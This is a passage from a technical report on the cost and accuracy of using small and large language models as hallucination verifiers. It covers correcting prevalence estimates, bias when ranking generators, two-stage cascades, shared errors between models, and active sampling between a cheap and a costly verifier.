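| 6,000 tokens of annotated examples | 7,700 | 10 | $775 | $15,500 |
| Ten claims, each checked in its own request | 15,700 | 400 | $1,770 | $35,400 |
| Ten claims, with 500 tokens of reasoning on each | 15,700 | 5,400 | $4,270 | $85,400 |

Luna costs a twentieth as much as Sol for both input and output. Even with ten separate requests per text, it costs half as much as Sol with the short prompt. Luna costs more only with the last prompt. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same rates for its small and mid-priced models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But Haiku's rates rise fivefold for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, so Sonnet costs only four times as much on very long sources.

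Discounts lower these totals. Developers charge less for input that repeats from one request to the next, such as a fixed set of examples at the start of the prompt. Repeated input costs a tenth of the normal rate on Luna and a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Sol. Once the examples are cached, the third prompt in the table would cost about $235 with Luna and $4,100 with GPT-6.2 Sol. Examples that change with each source, like those in FaithJudge, save money only when the team checks several texts against the same source. OpenAI also takes 30% off eligible background requests if the team accepts a wait of up to two hours, and 40% off if it accepts up to eight. Anthropic halves the price of requests sent in batches. Neither of these last two discounts helps a team that must check an answer while a user waits.

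A cheap model with an expensive prompt is worth using only if it detects enough hallucinations. In Factored Verification, ChatGPT with a separate request for each claim still scored 4 points below GPT-4 with a single reply. Those models are old, so a team would have to repeat the comparison with Luna and Sol. The team would also have to use Luna's general interface, because the Decisions API returns a choice without reasoning.

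Extra reasoning tokens can be worth buying for the larger model too. In Verma's legal test, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's detection rate for wrong page numbers in court opinions by 11 points and lowered its false-alarm rate by 3. Suppose Sol improved as much and needed 2,000 more output tokens per text, at a cost of 2 cents per text. At a prevalence of 5%, reasoning would catch 5.5 more errors per 1,000 texts for $20. That would be worth paying if a miss cost more than about $3.60, even without counting the savings from fewer false alarms.

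Labelling test data is a one-off cost that can exceed the total savings from using a cheaper verifier. In the earlier example, detecting a 5-point gap required about 460 hallucinated texts, so at a prevalence of 10% the team had to label about 4,600 texts. At $2 per text, that is $9,200. Luna costs $3.94 less than Sol per 1,000 source checks, so the team would have to check about 2.3 million texts to recover the cost of labelling. A team with fewer texts has little reason to run a large test just to justify a cheaper model, but it may still need labels to find out whether either model is good enough.

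### Estimating how often a generator hallucinates

A team that only wants to know how often its generator hallucinates does not need a correct verdict on every text. If it knows the verifier's error rates, it can correct the total. The share of flagged texts is made up of hits and false alarms, and solving that equation for the prevalence gives

estimated prevalence = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

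Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models and adds a confidence interval, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form above. Suppose Sol flags 32.1% of a month's texts and has the same error rates as on RAGTruth. The corrected estimate is (32.1 − 28.8) / (94.1 − 28.8), or 5%, so the uncorrected figure would overstate the hallucination rate about sixfold.

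If the error rates were known exactly, Luna would give the same 5% estimate but would need more texts. This is because the correction divides random error in the flagged share by the difference between the two rates, which is 28 points for Luna and 65 for Sol. The table gives the resulting standard errors, in percentage points, at a true prevalence of 5%.

| Verifier | Flagged share | Error from sampling 10,000 texts | Error from measuring false alarms on 500 sound texts | Price of 10,000 checks |
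|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 71.4% | 1.6 | 7.0 | $1.64 |
| Sol | 32.1% | 0.7 | 2.9 | $41 |
| pplx | 6.5% | 0.4 | 1.1 | $0.34 |

To match Sol's sampling error, Luna would have to check about 51,000 texts, which would still cost only about $8. Getting enough human labels is harder. With 500 labelled sound texts, Luna's false-alarm rate is so uncertain that an estimate of 5% is almost meaningless, and Luna would need about 2,800 to match Sol. Pplx does best because it raises few false alarms, and the false-alarm rate affects the estimate most when prevalence is low. A cheap verifier can therefore estimate a rate well if it seldom flags sound texts.

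Luna is better suited to tracking changes. If its error rates stay the same from month to month, the false-alarm rate cancels when the team subtracts one month's estimate from another's. A 5-point increase in true prevalence would raise the share Luna flags by 1.4 points, which large samples can detect.

In published work, the correction can depend heavily on a few labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. The paper used these rates to correct the model's results on 65,704 pairs, and set the estimate to zero whenever the model matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs. That threshold is the false-alarm rate measured from just three mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly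 be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

No correction can recover the true rate if the verifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case among AI agents that handle transactions for customers. The verifier caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and flagged nothing in the study's main batch. The paper concludes that a rate near zero from such a verifier carries almost no information.

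Another method, PPI++, starts from the share of hallucinations that people found in a labelled sample. It then adjusts that share according to whether the verifier flags more texts in the full collection than in the sample:

estimate = labelled share + λ × (flagged share of all texts − flagged share of the sample)

The weight λ is chosen to minimise random error, so an uninformative verifier gets a weight near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In simulations in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), this method worked better with poor verifiers than the Rogan-Gladen correction did. Every method still needs some human labels. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a proof that if a verifier is no more accurate than the systems it judges, correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

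### Ranking generators

A team choosing between two generators only needs to know which one hallucinates less. If the verifier has the same error rates on both, the measured difference in hallucination rates is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate), and the ranking stays the same. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), the verifier judges 90% of one class and 95% of the other correctly, so J is 0.85. Luna's J on RAGTruth is 0.28. A weak verifier can therefore rank generators correctly if the test is large enough to detect the reduced difference.

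Random errors rarely change a ranking much when the systems differ clearly. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of how safely models behave in different countries, randomly flipped verdicts 1,000 times, using the rates at which its verifier had disagreed with people as well as higher rates. The average correlation between the original and new rankings stayed between 0.93 and 0.98. Work by Brocai and Becker, cited in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found that verifiers disagree mostly about texts of similar quality, which also limits the effect on rankings.

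Neither result covers a verifier that is more accurate on one generator's texts than on another's. Pplx appears to be such a verifier, with a balanced accuracy of 54% on texts from the GPT models and 85% on those from Llama 2. Suppose that a strong generator hallucinates in 20% of its texts and a weak one in 15%, and that the verifier wrongly flags 3% of sound texts from both. With these balanced accuracies, it would detect 11% of the strong generator's hallucinated texts and 73% of the weak one's. It would then flag 4.6% of all the strong generator's texts and 13.5% of the weak one's. The team would wrongly conclude that the strong generator hallucinates far less, and checking more texts would only make them more confident in that conclusion.

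Correcting both totals with the same average error rates widens the false lead. With pplx's overall rates on RAGTruth, the estimates become 2% and 16%, and the lead grows from 9 points to 14. Fiedler found this kind of failure in real data. Two verifiers, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The table gives each verifier's J.

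| Subject | Verifier | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both verifiers judged Gemma 3's answers much less reliably than Qwen2.5's, so a shared family cannot be the whole explanation. A correction that assumed equal error rates favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In mathematics, the error rates were more alike, but Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts still showed a difference of 4.6 points in the opposite direction to the true difference of 0.3 points. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and distrusting a shared correction if the values clearly differ.

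A verifier from the same family as the generator may overstate the generator's accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Every model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because a wrong answer counted as correct when both models made the same mistake. A larger verifier does not remove this problem, since more of the generators it grades will be weaker than it is.

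For ranking generators, a verifier with steady error rates can be more useful than one with a higher average score. Luna's balanced accuracy on RAGTruth was only 62% to 66% across the three groups of generators, and Sol's was 78% to 81%. Pplx matched Sol overall but varied by 31 points between groups. A verifier can have similar balanced accuracy on two generators but different false-alarm rates, so the team should label some texts from every generator it ranks and compare both the false-alarm and miss rates before trusting the order.

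## Using the small model first and the large one when needed

A team does not have to send every text to the same model. In a cascade, one verifier checks everything and passes only the uncertain cases to another:

1. The small model reads the text and returns the probability p that it contains a hallucination.
2. Its confidence is p if it flags the text and 1 − p if it passes it. A probability of 0.03 is therefore a pass with confidence 0.97.
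3. If the confidence reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, the verdict stands.
4. Otherwise the large model checks the text without seeing the first verdict, and its own verdict counts.

The expected price of a check is

small model's price + share escalated × large model's price

At the prices given earlier, a million source checks cost $164 with GPT-6 Luna and $4,100 with GPT-6 Sol. If Luna checked every text and passed 30% of them to Sol, the total would be $164 + 0.3 × $4,100, or $1,394, about a third of the cost of using Sol alone. This cascade would stay cheaper than Sol alone until 96% of the texts went to both models. The average check would take about 0.9 seconds instead of 2, but a text checked by both models would take 2.3 seconds.

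### Where to put the thresholds

The steps above use one threshold for flags and passes alike. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, allow two. They study a cheap verifier that returns a score and a costly one, such as a human expert, whose verdict they treat as always right. Their scores give the probability that an answer is correct, so the account here reverses them. For each text, the policy can pass it, flag it or escalate it, and the best policy minimises

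share escalated + λ₁ × miss rate + λ₂ × false-alarm rate

where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ express how much each error matters. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the scores are calibrated, some optimal policy has two thresholds. It passes texts below the lower one, flags texts above the upper one and escalates the rest.

For a single text, passing costs p × M on average, flagging costs (1 − p) × A, and escalating costs L, where M is again the cost of a miss, A is the cost of a false alarm, and L is the price of the second check. The team should therefore pass a text if p is below L/M and flag it if p is above 1 − L/A. A source check with Sol costs 0.41 cents. If a miss costs 20 cents and a false alarm 1 cent, the thresholds are 2% and 59%. If a miss costs $40 and a false alarm $2, they move to 0.01% and 99.8%, and nearly every text should go to Sol. In practice Sol also makes mistakes, so escalation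 is worth somewhat less. Cascades make more sense when errors cost little or the second check is expensive. If the second check were a human reader at $2 a text and a miss still cost $40, a text could go out unread if p were below 5%.

The small model's scores must be calibrated, so that, for example, 10% of the texts with a score of 10% contain a hallucination. They must also be informative, which Kiyani and colleagues call sharp, meaning that many scores lie near 0 or 1. A verifier that gave every text a score of 5% would be perfectly calibrated if 5% of the texts contained a hallucination, but its scores would not help in choosing which texts to escalate.

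Current verifiers only partly meet these conditions. Liu and colleagues found that Luna's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 18 points, compared with 4 to 12 points for the other four decision models. The dataset explained 58% of the variation in this overconfidence and the model only 15%, so a confidence threshold that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Confidence also separated correct verdicts from wrong ones only moderately, with an AUROC of 0.67 for Luna and at most 0.73 for the others.

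A team can avoid relying on calibration by choosing the threshold on its own labelled texts. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, simulate the cascade at each threshold on about 100 labelled items. An item scores +1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the large model is right, and 0 otherwise. They then take the threshold that escalates the fewest items while satisfying

average score − 1.645 × standard deviation / √n ≥ −0.02

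The second term allows for chance. On one set of 100 items, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly 2 points, but the lower bound was a loss of 4.3 points, so the rule set the threshold at 0.95. The allowance reduced the risk of losing more than 2 points on new items from about 45% to about 5%. A team that has run a crossed comparison already has both models' verdicts on every text, so the simulation needs no further model calls.

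### How well cascades have worked

Li and colleagues used Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, first and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, when needed. In the first row of the table, the models checked 3,000 short answers from HaluEval, half of them hallucinated, against supplied evidence. In the other rows, the models chose the better of two responses.

| Items | Jev alone | Astra alone | Cascade | Share escalated | Price, as share of Astra's |
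|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval answers | 87.3% | 88.4% | 88.2% | 17% | 20% |
| RewardBench (chat, safety, reasoning) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE (correctness) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, second set | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

In every row, the cascade beat Astra or came within a point of it, but it saved little where Astra was much better than Jev. On HaluEval, Jev was about a point behind, so there was little to gain from escalating to Astra. The HaluEval threshold of 0.9 was not fixed in advance, unlike the rules for the other rows.

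A cheap first model is useful only if its confidence helps decide which cases to escalate to the larger model. When Li and colleagues replaced Jev with GPT-4.1 mini, the cascade still came within a point of Astra on RewardBench and JudgeBench. But it had to escalate 52% of the pairs on RewardBench and 92% on JudgeBench, which raised the price to 62% and 98% of Astra's.

Liu and colleagues built cascades using only cheap decision models. For each kind of error, they took the three with the highest balanced accuracy and put the strongest first. Each of the first two models sent the texts it was least confident about to the next model, up to half of those it received. Besides Luna, Jev, pplx and clef, the cascades used d1, a model from Liquid AI. The table gives balanced accuracy, and its "best cascade" column uses the escalation rates that scored highest on the test texts.

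| Kind of error | Models in order | First model alone | Best cascade | Sol | Difference from Sol with rates chosen on other texts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | pplx, Luna, Jev | 78.9% | 82.2% | 81.6% | +0.1 (−2.3 to 2.5) |
| Factual fabrication | Luna, Jev, pplx | 82.7% | 84.6% | 82.1% | +2.3 (−0.2 to 4.8) |
| Context inconsistency | pplx, Jev | 82.7% | 84.6% | 82.7% | +1.6 (−0.1 to 3.2) |
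| Logical inconsistency | pplx | 73.3% | 73.3% | 77.1% | −3.9 (−5.8 to −1.8) |
| Instruction inconsistency | pplx, clef, d1 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.9% | −7.4 (−9.7 to −5.0) |

The best cascades scored 0.6 to 2.6 points above Sol on the first three kinds of error, at 1% to 3% of its price. With escalation rates chosen on other texts, the intervals for all three differences include zero, so the evidence shows only that these cascades roughly matched Sol. On the last two kinds, they scored 4 to 7 points below Sol. For logical inconsistencies, escalating any texts lowered the score.

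The later models in these cascades are weaker overall than the first, but they helped on the first three kinds of error. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, also found that a weaker second model can help. Their method samples several answers to a question from the generator and measures how much they disagree. It passes the answer if they disagree little and flags it if they disagree strongly. If disagreement is moderate, a second model answers the same question, and the method compares the two models' answers. On general knowledge questions, answers from a weaker model improved the best achievable detection of Llama 3 70B's hallucinations.

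### Hallucinations that never reach the large model

A cascade's main weakness is that the large model cannot correct a confident mistake by the small one. The table gives invented results for 1,000 texts.

| Small model's verdict | Hallucinated texts (50) | Sound texts (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident flag | 25 | 19 |
| Uncertain, so escalated | 15 | 266 |
| Confident pass | 10 | 665 |

Even if the large model judged all 281 escalated texts correctly, the cascade would catch only 40 of the 50 hallucinations (80%), because the small model confidently passed the other ten.

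Liu and colleagues found that Luna gave 65% of its verdicts a confidence of 0.9 or more, averaged over the five kinds of error, and that 23% of those verdicts were wrong. These confident mistakes made up 47% of all its errors. None of these studies tested a cascade from Luna to Sol. If one accepted Luna's verdicts at a confidence of 0.9 or more and sent the other texts to Sol, about 15% of all verdicts would be Luna's mistakes, left uncorrected. Sol alone was wrong on 17% to 20% of the texts, depending on how one weights the collections. For the cascade to match that, Sol would have to be right on about nine in ten of the texts sent to it, which are likely to be the harder ones. Sol's confidence is an even poorer guide to which texts a person should read next, since 69% of its errors had a confidence of at least 0.9.

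Which of Luna's verdicts need a second check also depends on the kind of mistake it makes. On ContraDoc's self-contradictory documents, Luna missed 56% of the errors, so its passes are unreliable. On source checks, it missed very few errors but wrongly flagged most of the sound texts, so the team could accept every pass and send every flag to Sol. If 5% of texts contained hallucinations, this would cost $3.09 per 1,000 texts instead of $4.10. It could not produce more false alarms than Sol alone, and it would miss at most one more hallucination per 1,000 texts.

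Sometimes no confidence threshold works for deciding when to escalate. Li and colleagues tested Jev on 200 general responses that had human hallucination labels but no source to check against. Jev was right on 53.5% of them with an average confidence of 0.91, and the AUROC of its confidence was 0.498, no better than chance. Escalating to GPT-5.4 would not have helped much, because it was right on only 56%.

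In ordinary use, nobody checks the small model's confident verdicts, so the team would not notice mistakes among them. The algorithm of Kiyani and colleagues therefore sends a small random share of these verdicts to the costly verifier and moves the thresholds if it finds too many errors. It gives each random check more weight when such checks are rarer, so that the sample represents all the confident verdicts. In the invented example, checking 5% of the confident passes would add 34 calls per 1,000 texts, which would cost 14 cents with Sol. It would expose about one missed hallucination in every 2,000 texts, so the team would need to check a large volume of texts to measure the miss rate well.

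Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, where a model proposed one digit at a time. When the strong verifier checked every step, the model solved 44.2% of the puzzles and used 5.3 strong checks per puzzle. With the algorithm, it solved 43.1% and used 2.9 strong checks, while with the weak verifier alone it solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak verifier's scores were less decisive, the model solved 60% with the algorithm and used 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when it always used the strong verifier.

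### Whether the two models make the same mistakes

Passing a text to the large model, whether by escalation or as a random check, helps only if the large model does not repeat the small one's mistake. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, pplx and Sol were both wrong on 4% of the texts in source checks, so given pplx's error rates, Sol would have corrected about 70% of pplx's mistakes. On logical inconsistencies, Sol would have corrected little more than a third. Li and colleagues found that Astra corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench.

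Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found far more overlap. Jev and three cheap language models graded the same essays, dialogues and answers against written criteria. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. With more expensive models from the same three developers, the share was 94.8%. With the cheap models as the second stage, cascades that started with Jev therefore gained at most 2.7 points over the best single model, even with the threshold chosen on the test items. However, on seven of nine collections, a cascade matched the best language model for less than half its price.

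Some of these shared errors may come from doubtful labels. Where several people had rated an item, they disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Grading an essay is also more subjective than solving JudgeBench's problems, where a reasoning model can work out the right answer. Checking a text against a source probably falls between the two.

Two models from one family might share more errors than two from different families, because their developer trained them on similar data. Three studies have measured this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task similar to checking a claim against a source. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used multiple-choice questions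 and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Study | Models | Measure | Effect of sharing a family or developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 large and mid-sized models | Correlation of errors | +0.05 (0.44 against 0.39) |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading models | Correlation of errors | −0.02 (0.40 against 0.42) |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, first dataset | Correlation of errors | −0.08 |
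| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, second dataset | Correlation of errors | +0.19 |
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | 349 open models | Same wrong answer | +7 points |
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | 71 models | Same wrong answer | +2 points |

The effect of two models sharing a family is usually small and sometimes negative. Kohli's figure comes closest to the team's situation because it is based on pairs such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But there were only two such pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different families.

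A model's ability seems to matter more than which company made it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models share more errors, even when they come from different companies. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. The correlation is low partly because two models with very different error rates cannot have perfectly correlated errors. Still, a small and a large model from one family may share fewer errors than two large models from rival companies.

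*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) confirms that verifiers also tend to accept wrong answers from generators in their own model family. If the generator and both the small and large verifiers share a family, both stages of a cascade may accept the same hallucination.

None of these studies measured how much the errors of Luna and Sol overlap, or how often a large model repeats the confident errors of a smaller one from its own family. The team can count these repeated errors in its own test. If the large model also misjudges most of the texts that the small one confidently gets wrong, a stricter threshold will add cost and correct few errors.

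### Combining two verifiers to estimate a rate

A team that only wants to know how often its generator hallucinates can combine the models differently. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) run the cheap verifier on every text and the costly one on a random share π. They then correct the cheap verifier's total by its average difference from the costly verifier on the sample, as PPI++ with λ = 1 does using human verdicts. This gives an unbiased estimate of the share of texts that the costly verifier would flag if it checked them all. Unlike a cascade, the method gives every text a chance of reaching the costly verifier, so the estimate accounts for the cheap one's confident mistakes.

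Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive the sampling share that gives the most precise estimate for a fixed budget:

π = √[(c / C) × m / (v − m)]

Here c and C are the prices of the cheap and the costly verdict, and m is the share of texts on which the two disagree. The variance of the costly verdict is v, which equals h × (1 − h) if the costly verifier flags a share h of the texts. Suppose the costly verifier flags 20% of the texts, the two disagree on 4%, and the cheap one costs 1/25 as much. Then v is 0.16, and the team should send about 12% of the texts to the costly verifier. That would give the same precision as the costly verifier alone for 45% of the price.

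If m is close to v or above it, the cheap verifier does not help and the team should use only the costly one. This is the case on source checks when Luna is the cheap verifier and Sol the costly one. At a prevalence of 5%, Sol would flag 32% of the texts, which makes v about 0.22, while Luna would flag 71%, so the two must disagree on at least 39%. Pplx would flag 6.5% and disagree with Sol on at least 26%, which is also too much. The method also estimates the share of texts that the costly verifier would flag, which for Sol is far above the true rate. To estimate the true rate directly, people have to provide the costly verdicts.

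In a refined version, the probability that the larger verifier checks a text rises with the square root of the smaller verifier's expected squared error on that text, and above a cut-off the larger verifier checks every text. This saves the most when the smaller verifier is reliable on some texts and poor on others. It requires an estimate of where the smaller verifier is likely to be wrong, and a team has little basis for one at the start. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this "cold start" as a practical difficulty.
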